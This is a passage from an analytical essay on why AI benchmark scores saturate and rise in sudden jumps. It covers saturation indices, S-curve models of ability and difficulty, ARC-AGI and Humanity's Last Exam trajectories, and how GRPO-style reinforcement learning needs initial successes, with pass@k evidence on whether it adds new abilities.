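The denominator of $R$ is the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if the benchmark used a different sample of similar tasks. When the fifth model scores the same as the first, $R$ is 0 and the index $S$ is 1. As the gap grows, $S$ falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when $S$ is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

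Akhtar and colleagues set the effective number of tasks, $n_{\text{eff}}$, to the square root of the actual number, $n$. The ordinary formula would use $n$ itself, but some of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of tasks, and using $n$ for these would make even a trivial gap count as a clear difference between models.

This choice can change the index greatly. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92.5% on a benchmark of 400 tasks. Using the square root of 400, which is 20, as the sample size gives a standard error of 7.6 percentage points, an $R$ of about 0.33 and an index of about 0.90, on the border of very high saturation. Using all 400 tasks gives a standard error of 1.7 points, an $R$ of 1.46 and an index of about 0.12, which is in the low band.

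In general, the index for the full number of tasks equals the published index raised to the power $\sqrt{n}$. For MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the index would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, although the five best models all score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Most people would call that test saturated, so the reduced sample size gives a more sensible result here. The full-size index also fits poorly with the study's rule that two models are statistically alike if their gap is below 1.96 standard errors. In the example with 400 tasks, the gap of 1.46 standard errors meets that rule, but the full-size index is only 0.12.

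Akhtar and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, when they used the full number of tasks, and 48.3% did when they used the three best models instead of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both comparisons. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

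The index also leaves out half of the study's definition of saturation, the requirement that scores be close to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model always reaches it. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, but its best models score only about 79%, so by the study's own distinction it is stagnant rather than saturated.

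### What the sixty benchmarks show

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend with age was not statistically significant. The data are also a single snapshot of each benchmark at its current age, so they cannot show how long any benchmark took to saturate. Still, the figure for the young benchmarks means that a test often stops separating the leading models within two years of its release.

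When a statistical model included all the recorded properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer tasks were more saturated. The result for size is partly built into the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore gets a lower index for the same gap. More heavily cited benchmarks were also more saturated, but the connection was no longer significant once Akhtar and colleagues allowed for age.

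They also found no sign that private test sets protect against saturation, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. The study provides little support for that advice, which may still be right, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time. ARC-AGI is a better-documented example of saturation despite secrecy, since models saturated its first two versions on hidden tasks.

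Benchmarks written by experts seemed to saturate more slowly than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example of a benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, treating its first two versions as one. It has since saturated, though expert authorship may have delayed this. On ARC-AGI-1 the leading models now have identical scores, which gives an index of exactly 1. On ARC-AGI-2 the best score is now 95.8%, and even if the fifth-best model scored as low as 90%, the index would be about 0.75. The third version came out too late for the study, and its scores have risen even faster.

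### Score curves before 2022

Long flat periods that end in a sudden rise are older than today's language models. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from the website Papers With Code. They looked for typical shapes among the curves of record scores, using only curves with at least five records over at least a year. A clustering program sorted the 1,079 curves that qualified into three groups:

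| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

ARC-AGI-1 belongs in the last and smallest group. ImageNet, an image recognition test that drove much of the progress in computer vision, is an example of steady growth. Sudden late rises were therefore common, but not the usual pattern.

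Ott and colleagues point out that a curve can be flat because methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the highest level the test allows. It's impossible to tell which from the curve alone. The slow years of ARC-AGI-1 are hard to interpret for the same reason, since methods were weak and few people were trying.

They also measured how large each new record was, as a share of the benchmark's whole recorded rise:

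$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Here $R_i$ is the new record, $R_{i-1}$ the previous one, $A$ the first reported result and $M$ the last. This makes tests with different scales comparable, but a jump from 90% to 92% looks as large as one from 5% to 90% if each is the only gain recorded on its benchmark. A test that researchers abandoned at 40% also appears to have finished rising. In language processing, large jumps clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, which Ott and colleagues tentatively attribute to a general improvement in language models while scores on the tests could still rise. That resembles the summer of 2026, when the same few models raised the scores on several tests at once.

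The comparison with recent benchmarks is limited because the data end in mid-2022, and researchers in that period often built a system for a single task. A new general-purpose model can now attempt dozens of benchmarks within days of its release, so sudden gains on one are more likely to coincide with sudden gains on others.

### Benchmarks that leave no curve

Most benchmarks never produce a curve that can be studied. Of the 3,765 in Ott and colleagues' collection, only 1,935, or 51%, had results from three or more different dates, and the three typical shapes come from 654 of those. Akhtar and colleagues also required a benchmark from the developers' reports to appear in at least five of them, and they dropped benchmarks without current leaderboards. Both analyses therefore leave out tests that researchers tried a few times and then forgot, whether they were too easy, too hard or of no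 interest.

The benchmarks people remember probably saturated faster than average, because a rise from 5% to 98% in a year is more likely to make news than a rise from 20% to 35%. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker says that most benchmarks saturate within months and very good ones last a year or two. Akhtar and colleagues' figures suggest a slower pace, since 57% of the benchmarks under two years old were not highly saturated. The speaker was giving an impression, and the study leaves out many benchmarks, but its sample includes some that few people would think to cite.

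Replacing benchmarks also hides the slow ones, because fast ones saturate before anyone replaces them. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists nine tests in its current index and 14 "legacy" ones, including MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam. For SWE-bench, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a new set of tasks came out before the frontier score on the old one had reached 90%. If testers stop reporting scores on a benchmark when the frontier score is 60%, the benchmark never completes its crossing and is left out of any list of crossing times.

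Starting scores are also low because benchmark makers choose hard questions. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) advise that leading models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, because a test on which they already score 80% has no room left. They also cite Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, who recommends questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. If benchmark makers follow such advice, scores on many new tests will start near zero, however capable models are in general.

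Humanity's Last Exam selected directly for low scores by testing each proposed question on leading models and rejecting those the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and human reviewers reduced these to the final set. This filter also keeps questions that a model missed by chance. If a model can answer a question one time in five, it will fail on a single try 80% of the time, and the question will pass the filter. When the same model takes the finished exam, it will get some of these questions right without having improved. Some of the 8.3% score at launch may have come from such questions, so a first score above 5% on a filtered test is weaker evidence of progress than the same score on an unfiltered one.

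A fair estimate of how quickly benchmarks typically saturate would follow every benchmark whose frontier score has passed 5% until it reaches 90%, or until the last date a leading model was tested on it. Benchmarks that had not reached 90% by then would be counted as unfinished instead of being left out of the average. Neither Ott and colleagues nor Akhtar and colleagues did this, and the necessary scores do not exist for many abandoned benchmarks.

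## Why scores stay flat and then climb steeply

Scores on a benchmark can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply, even if AI models improve at a constant pace and nobody trains them for the test. If most of the tasks are about equally hard, a small improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to solving most. This effect is large enough to account for the speed of the rise on ARC-AGI-2, but it explains only a small part of the change in ARC-AGI-3 scores between July and September 2026.

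### The S-curve and the crossing time

The standard model of this effect comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each AI model a number for its ability, $a$, and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, $d$. The expected score is a logistic function of the difference:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(a-d)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The steepness $k$ determines how much a given gain in ability changes the score. The formula becomes simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the score divided by what is missing to 100%:

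$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = k(a-d)$$

Log-odds therefore rise in a straight line with ability, but the score does not. As the log-odds climb from −5 to 0 in five equal steps, the score goes from 0.7% to 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%. Someone looking only at the scores would see almost no progress for two steps and then a breakthrough.

The crossing from 5% to 90% runs from log-odds of −ln 19 to ln 9. If ability grows at a rate $g$, the log-odds grow at $kg$, and the crossing time is

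$$T = \frac{\ln 19 + \ln 9}{kg} \approx \frac{5.14}{kg}$$

This formula does not include difficulty. Models start improving later on a harder benchmark, but their scores then rise just as fast, so the length of the flat period does not predict the speed of the climb.

How steeply scores climb depends largely on how similar the tasks are in difficulty. The post *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that a benchmark whose tasks are equally difficult is very sensitive to progress, but only within a narrow range of ability. A benchmark with tasks of widely varying difficulty registers progress over a longer range, with few tasks at each level. Suppose all the tasks are equally hard and the climb takes ten months. If half of them were harder by about nine months of model progress, the climb would take almost sixteen months.

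### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Using the formula requires a scale for ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on the same benchmark can be compared directly, and the difficulties of two benchmarks can be compared when the same model was tested on both. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the scores. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark to 0 and its steepness to 1.

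Although the program received no release dates, the estimated ability of the leading models rose roughly in a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so 0.55 units correspond to about 13 index points. Epoch AI now reports gains of 14 points a year for the frontier since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning. Another Epoch AI analysis found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration,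 but their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

Growth is steady only on this scale. Stretching the upper end of the scale and changing the score curves to match would fit the data just as well, but the same progress would appear to accelerate. Ho and colleagues also relate their scale to the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person needs for them. On that measure, a gain of 0.55 units a year means tasks about 7.6 times as long each year. The index can show whether scores on one benchmark rose faster than general progress would predict, but not whether progress is linear in any deeper sense.

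The exact S-shape is also an assumption. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the logistic curve. Both shapes produce a flat stretch followed by a climb, so the argument still holds, but calculations near the ends of the scale are less reliable than those in the middle.

### ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam on this scale

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the same difficulty for ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but a steepness of 0.21 per index point for ARC-AGI-1 and 0.08 for WeirdML. Scores therefore rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI-1 and about 35 on WeirdML.

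For the other two benchmarks in the table, the steepness is a rough estimate from the scores and index values of two models.

| Benchmark | Steepness per index point | Crossing time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 4.6 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 0.19 | about 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.21 | 21 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 0.43 | 10 months |

On ARC-AGI-1, the curve gives an expected score of 2% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 3% for GPT-4o fourteen months later. It gives 59% for o3, which scored 53%, and 97% for Claude Fable 5, which scored 98.5%. Some agreement is guaranteed because ARC-AGI scores help determine the curve. Still, the curve shows how language models could improve noticeably between 2023 and 2024 while their scores on the puzzles barely rose. By this curve, the frontier rose from 5% to 90% in about 17 months, between September 2024 and February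 2026. The rise takes four and a half to six years when counted from the program-search entry of 2020, but that entry did not measure language models' ability.

The ARC-AGI-2 estimate is based on o3, which scored 3.0% at an index value of 147.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 92.5% at 161.1. For two models between them, it predicts 29% for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31%, and about 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6%. A model's general ability therefore predicts its score only loosely. The predicted crossing time is ten months, within the observed range of 8 to 14 months.

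Scores may climb more steeply on ARC-AGI-2 than on its predecessor because its designers removed tasks that brute-force search could solve, which left fewer easy tasks to raise early scores. If developers trained their models on similar puzzles, that would also make the estimated climb steeper, because scores would then rise faster than general ability.

On Humanity's Last Exam, o1 scored 8.3% and Gemini 3 Pro, about ten index points higher, scored 38.3%. The exam's curve is therefore less than half as steep as ARC-AGI-2's. Progress since then has been even slower than the table suggests. At the average pace from January 2025 to September 2026, measured in log-odds, the crossing would take three years. The natural explanation is that the exam's questions vary widely in difficulty because they cover so many subjects. But the curve would also be shallow if knowledge of rare facts grew more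 slowly than the abilities that dominate the index, and overall scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

### Chained steps and squared move counts

Many tasks require a series of correct steps. If a task has ten independent steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task 2.8% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 98% it does so 82% of the time.

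Chaining steepens the curve most at the bottom. With $n$ steps and a reliability of $p$ per step, the log-odds of the whole task rise

$$\frac{n(1-p)}{1-p^n}$$

times as fast as those of a single step. For ten steps the factor is 3.1 at 70% reliability, 1.5 at 90% and 1.1 at 98%. Over the full range from 5% to 90%, ten-step tasks cross in about two thirds of the time that single steps would need. Real tasks are more forgiving when a model can notice a mistake and correct it.

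Every ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels, and a player must finish each one to reach the next. Later levels carry more weight. Suppose a game has six levels, and a model plays as efficiently as a person and has the same chance of finishing each level it reaches. A 47% chance per level then gives an average score of 7.8%, which is what GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. A chance just under 90% gives 62.7%, the score of GPT-6 Astra on the same harness. So the score can rise eightfold when the success rate per level less than doubles.

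Squaring the ratio of human moves to AI moves has a similar effect. A model that takes three times as many moves as a human to finish a level earns 11% of the credit, one that takes 1.5 times as many earns 44%, and one that takes 1.1 times as many earns 83%. Without squaring, the figures would be 33%, 67% and 91%.

Squaring probably did more to lower weak models' scores than to drive the rise that summer. ARC Prize found a "binary-like pattern": once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. On the more generous harness, Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after they could finish the games.

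The same finding weakens the six-level calculation. If understanding the mechanics makes every level of a game manageable, success on one level is not independent of success on the next. The score then comes closer to the share of games a model understands, and chaining the levels affects it less.

### Was steady growth enough for ARC-AGI-3?

The frontier gains 14 or 15 index points a year, or a little over two points in eight weeks. If ARC-AGI-3 were as steep as ARC-AGI-1, two points would have raised the score from 7.8% to about 12%. If it were as steep as ARC-AGI-2, the score would have reached 17%, but Astra scored 62.7%.

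A curve with a steepness of about 1.4, nearly seven times that of ARC-AGI-1, could close the gap. Earlier results make this unlikely. Claude Opus 4.6, six points below GPT-5.6 Sol on the index, scored 0.50%, whereas a steepness of 1.4 would have put it below 0.01%. The two models' scores imply a steepness of about 0.46, close to that of ARC-AGI-2. This evidence isn't conclusive, because random play sometimes completes a game's first level, which keeps even weak models slightly above zero, and because the organisers changed the instructions between the two tests.

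The six-level calculation reduces the required gain in log-odds only from 3.0 to 2.2. At ARC-AGI-2's steepness, a gain of 2.2 is still about five index points, or four and a half months of growth at the usual rate.

Ability may instead have jumped. The trend of 14 points a year is an average over releases that arrive in uneven steps. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, which was 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released twelve weeks earlier. A jump of about seven points would have been enough to raise scores on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 62.7% if its curve is as steep as ARC-AGI-2's. The S-curve would then explain why scores rose so much, but the jump in ability would still need an explanation.

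The first part of the rise is harder to explain this way. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have nearly the same index values, 161.1 and 161.6, yet they scored 7.8% and 30.2%. Each index value has a 90% credible interval of roughly three points either way, so Opus 5 could be three or four points more capable than the estimates suggest, which would be about enough to explain the gap. A simpler explanation is that Opus 5 was better at this particular kind of task. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model can have a low index value even if it is very capable in its own field, and Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test with images.

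Scores also depend on how a model is run. On the same harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on reasoning effort. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by changing two settings. In log-odds, that gain was almost half as large as the gain from Sol to Astra. A single number for ability doesn't account for these effects. Steady general progress therefore explains perhaps ten of the 55 points, and the rest must come from an unusually large jump in ability, from skills specific to the test, or from the way the models used their notes and reasoning.

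### The debate over metrics

Researchers had already argued about sudden gains between language models of different sizes. On some tasks, small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well, and researchers called the abilities behind these jumps emergent. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most such jumps came from the choice of metric. A model that multiplies two numbers gets credit only if every digit is right, so its score behaves like that of a chained task. The jumps largely turned into smooth curves under metrics that gave credit for nearly right answers.

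Zhengxiao Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some thresholds remain even under smooth metrics. On several tasks, performance rose above guessing only once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain value. Ho and colleagues cite a later paper on the subject by Schaeffer and others for the narrower point that the predictability of benchmark performance depends on the metric.

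ARC-AGI supports both sides. The first two versions give no credit for a grid that is almost right, and on the third version, ARC Prize found that models scoring close to zero still showed partial understanding. A measure of how well models predicted the effects of single moves would probably have shown progress in the spring of 2026, when the official score showed almost none. Such a measure would be more useful than the score for anyone who wants early warning of a rise.

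But a different metric would not have removed the need for better models. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, language models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, long after reasoning models had mastered it. The rise therefore followed a real change in method, which is compatible with the S-curve because a better method raises the growth rate $g$. At the 6 points a year that models without extended reasoning gained, the crossing on ARC-AGI-1 would take about four years instead of 21 months.

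Strict metrics also have a practical justification. A bug fix that fails one of its tests may be useless to the person who asked for it, even when most of the code is right. If models suddenly become able to finish whole tasks, that matters to users, even if their performance on individual steps improved gradually.

### Why the last points come slowly

The S-curve is flat at both the bottom and the top because gains in ability there lead to few additional solved tasks. Near the top, only the hardest tasks remain, and going from 90% to 99% takes nearly half as much progress in ability as going from 5% to 90%.

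Faulty tasks slow the climb further because, as Ho and colleagues note, they put a ceiling on the score. With a ceiling of 92%, going from 5% to 90% takes about 30% longer than with a ceiling of 100%. If the ceiling is 90% or less, the score never reaches 90%.

Ambiguous tasks lower scores less, because a model may guess the intended answer. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks have two equally valid answers and the answer key lists only one, a perfect solver with one try per task would lose five percentage points on average. With two tries, it could submit both answers and lose nothing.

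*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) estimated such ceilings from record scores on five benchmarks. Its curves level off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. Each estimate rests on only seven or eight scores, and the method gave an impossible ceiling of 104% for a programming test. For two other tests, including MATH, a straight line fitted better than any S-curve. The figures for MMLU and GPQA Diamond are plausible but too uncertain to show how many questions are faulty.

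The leading models have identical scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and no model has scored higher, which suggests a ceiling. If they were failing for lack of ability, their scores would probably differ occasionally, and newer models would probably gain a little. A shared obstacle, such as a task with a wrong or ambiguous answer, seems more likely, although ARC Prize's results do not show which tasks the models failed.

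The case is weaker for ARC-AGI-2. Steady growth along its estimated curve would have taken the frontier score from 92.5% in July 2026 to about 99% in mid-November, but the actual score reached only 95.8%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the organisers tested every ARC-AGI-2 task on people to make sure it was solvable. This makes impossible tasks unlikely but does not rule out tasks with a second reasonable answer. The shortfall is also only about four tasks out of 120, which could be due to chance or a slightly wrong curve.

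## Why reinforcement learning needs a first few successes

The S-curve takes the pace of improvement as given. With reinforcement learning, that pace also depends on how often a model already succeeds, because a model that never solves a task earns no reward to learn from. Once a few attempts succeed, training makes success more frequent, and the extra successes make further training more effective. Developers can therefore start training efficiently on tasks like those in a benchmark at about the time models can first solve some of the benchmark. The threshold is not sharp, though, and developers have ways to train a model even while its score is zero.

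### One round of training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

In each round, the model makes a group of separate attempts at the same task. The attempts differ because a language model picks each next word partly at random. The program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

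$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. The advantage $A_i$ is positive for attempts that score above the average and negative for those that score below it. Training slightly changes the model's weights to make the words in above-average attempts more likely and the words in below-average attempts less likely.

If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all 16 succeed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that a task without a single correct attempt contributes nothing under GRPO or three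 related algorithms.

DeepSeek's original experiments partly avoided this problem because a second trained model scored the attempts, so two wrong answers could receive different rewards. Right-or-wrong checks are harder to fool, but they often give every attempt in a group the same reward.

### How often a group is useful

A group is useful if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If the model's pass rate on a task is $p$ and it makes $G$ independent attempts, the chance of a useful group is

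$$U = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

The second term is the chance that all attempts fail, and the third the chance that all succeed. For groups of 16:

| Pass rate | Chance of a useful group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

When the pass rate $p$ is very low, the chance of at least one success in $G$ attempts is roughly $G$ times $p$. A developer can therefore make up for a pass rate ten times lower by making ten times as many attempts, so 5% is a convenient mark rather than a real boundary. But at a pass rate of 0.1%, a single success takes a thousand attempts on average.

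If a model has the same pass rate on many similar tasks, and each useful group raises its odds of success by 5%, going from a pass rate of 0.1% to 5% takes about 1,300 groups. Going from 5% to 90% takes only about 120, and going from 90% to 99% takes about another 145. The first stretch is shorter than the second in log-odds, so it would take fewer groups if every group were useful. Because few groups are useful at low pass rates, it takes about eleven times as many. Real groups vary in how much they improve the model, and a developer may have other ways to improve it, but constant training effort can produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

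A benchmark score averages a model's pass rates on individual tasks, so it doesn't show how those rates vary. A model that scores 5% might solve every task one time in twenty, in which case most groups are useful, or it might always solve one task in twenty and never the others, in which case none are. Actual models seem to fall in between. GPT-5 Pro solved partly different problems in its two runs on FrontierMath Tier 4, so its pass rate on at least some of them was neither zero nor 100%.

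The first success is especially rare when a task requires many steps in a row. In an example from *E3-TIR* (2026), ten steps with a 50% chance of success each give a pass rate of about 0.1%. Raising the chance per step to 80% lifts the pass rate to almost 11% and the share of useful groups from under 2% to about 84%. General improvements to a model can therefore raise its pass rate on a benchmark enough for reinforcement learning to work, even if they weren't aimed at that benchmark.

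### Runs with no reward and the practice of discarding groups

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model couldn't do the chosen task at all. Better training settings don't solve this problem. *LLMZero* (2026) used an AI system to search for good training schedules, but on nine chemistry subtasks the score stayed at 0% under every method. The four-billion-parameter model could not write valid chemical formulas in the required notation.

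Training on a mix of easy and hard tasks hides the problem, because the average reward rises while the model improves on the easy ones. *POPE* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model gets better at the tasks it already solves and makes no progress on the rest, even with more tasks per step or a longer run.

As the model improves, more groups contain only correct answers. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore discards every group whose attempts all succeed or all fail, and draws new tasks until mixed groups fill the batch. The system trained a 32-billion-parameter model with 16 attempts per task. Discarding the uninformative groups raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. The developers added this technique last, after several others, so its contribution might have differed in another order.

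Discarding groups saves training effort but does not make hard tasks easier to learn. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) notes that discarding them biases training towards tasks of medium difficulty, because hard tasks usually produce only failures. It recommends making more attempts at hard tasks instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that on hard tasks, discarding groups strengthens the push away from wrong answers but barely strengthens the push towards right ones.

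An older and simpler approach is to keep the successful attempts and train the model on them as ordinary text. This also requires a first success, but it doesn't need a failure for comparison, so a group of 16 attempts still provides training text when all of them are correct. DeepSeek compared two forms of this approach with GRPO on a small model. Training on fresh attempts from the model as it improved worked better than training on a fixed set from the original model, although the difference appeared only later in training. GRPO did better than both. DeepSeek attributed this to GRPO penalising wrong answers and rewarding good ones in proportion to their scores.

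### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If reinforcement learning only works on tasks that a model sometimes solves, it might be making existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@256 indicates how many tasks the model can solve at all. A model that solves a task in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

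In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about nine percentage points more of one mathematics benchmark than the trained version. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

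Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set of 25 problems, 24 had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning. They also found that an original model could solve nearly all the problems it could solve after reinforcement learning. They concluded that the original model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and that a model can get past this limit by learning from a stronger model's solutions.

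The useful-group formula explains part of this result. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem in their own training runs. At a pass rate of 1% per attempt, only about 8% of these groups are useful, although the original model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts. Training therefore has the least effect on the problems that give the original model its advantage at high $k$.

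*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 does not prove that a model has learned nothing new. Raising a problem's pass rate from one in eight to eight in eight adds nothing to pass@256, since 256 attempts would have solved it anyway, but it can make rarer solutions to other problems less likely. In the paper's run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

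Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The newly solvable problems are evidence of new abilities, though not conclusive, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

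Other experiments from 2026 also found that models learned to solve some problems but lost the ability to solve others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO newly solved 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3%, whereas one trained with a modified version gained 6.3% and lost only 2.8%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the particular training method rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

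Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested how the choice of problems matters. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on easy problems, hard problems or the full set, and then measured pass@128 on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
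| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage best, but the trained model beat the original by at most 1.1 points and did slightly worse on Minerva. With four times as much training, the model solved more and more of the problems it previously couldn't, but forgot how to solve easier ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier results conflict, because forgetting hides the gains on familiar kinds of problems, while a model has little to forget on unfamiliar ones.

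This explanation fits ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model for much longer than usual. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL kept expanding what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, but levelled off on others. ARC-AGI puzzles were also unfamiliar to language models at first, so long training may add the most on tasks like these.

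The newest results leave open whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school arithmetic problems. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, which is true of most of it, but the second increase contradicts the claim that such training always narrows the range of problems a model can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives stronger support to the sceptics. It gave the original version of a small model 64 attempts at each of 29 problems that the model had solved only after training, and the original version solved all of them.

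Most of these experiments used models with between one and seven billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the programming-tools company Cursor, is an exception. Cursor found that both the average result and the best of several attempts improved throughout training. This is a company's account of its own product, but it suggests that the narrowing in smaller experiments may not apply to large-scale training on varied tasks.

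The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new solution. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking every solution was already possible. But a solution that would take a billion attempts to find is, in practice, new to anyone using the model.

Benchmark scores can rise quickly even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at problems it can already sometimes solve. This matters for ARC-AGI because it allows only a few tries per puzzle. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the original model solved 28.5% of OlympiadBench problems on the first try and 78.5% within 256 tries. A training method that made it solve all of those problems on the first try would have added 50 points without teaching it anything new, although the method they used, GRPO, added only 11. If sceptics are right that reinforcement learning adds only reliability,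 the score stops rising once it reaches the share of problems the original model could solve in many tries, and further gains need a better original model.

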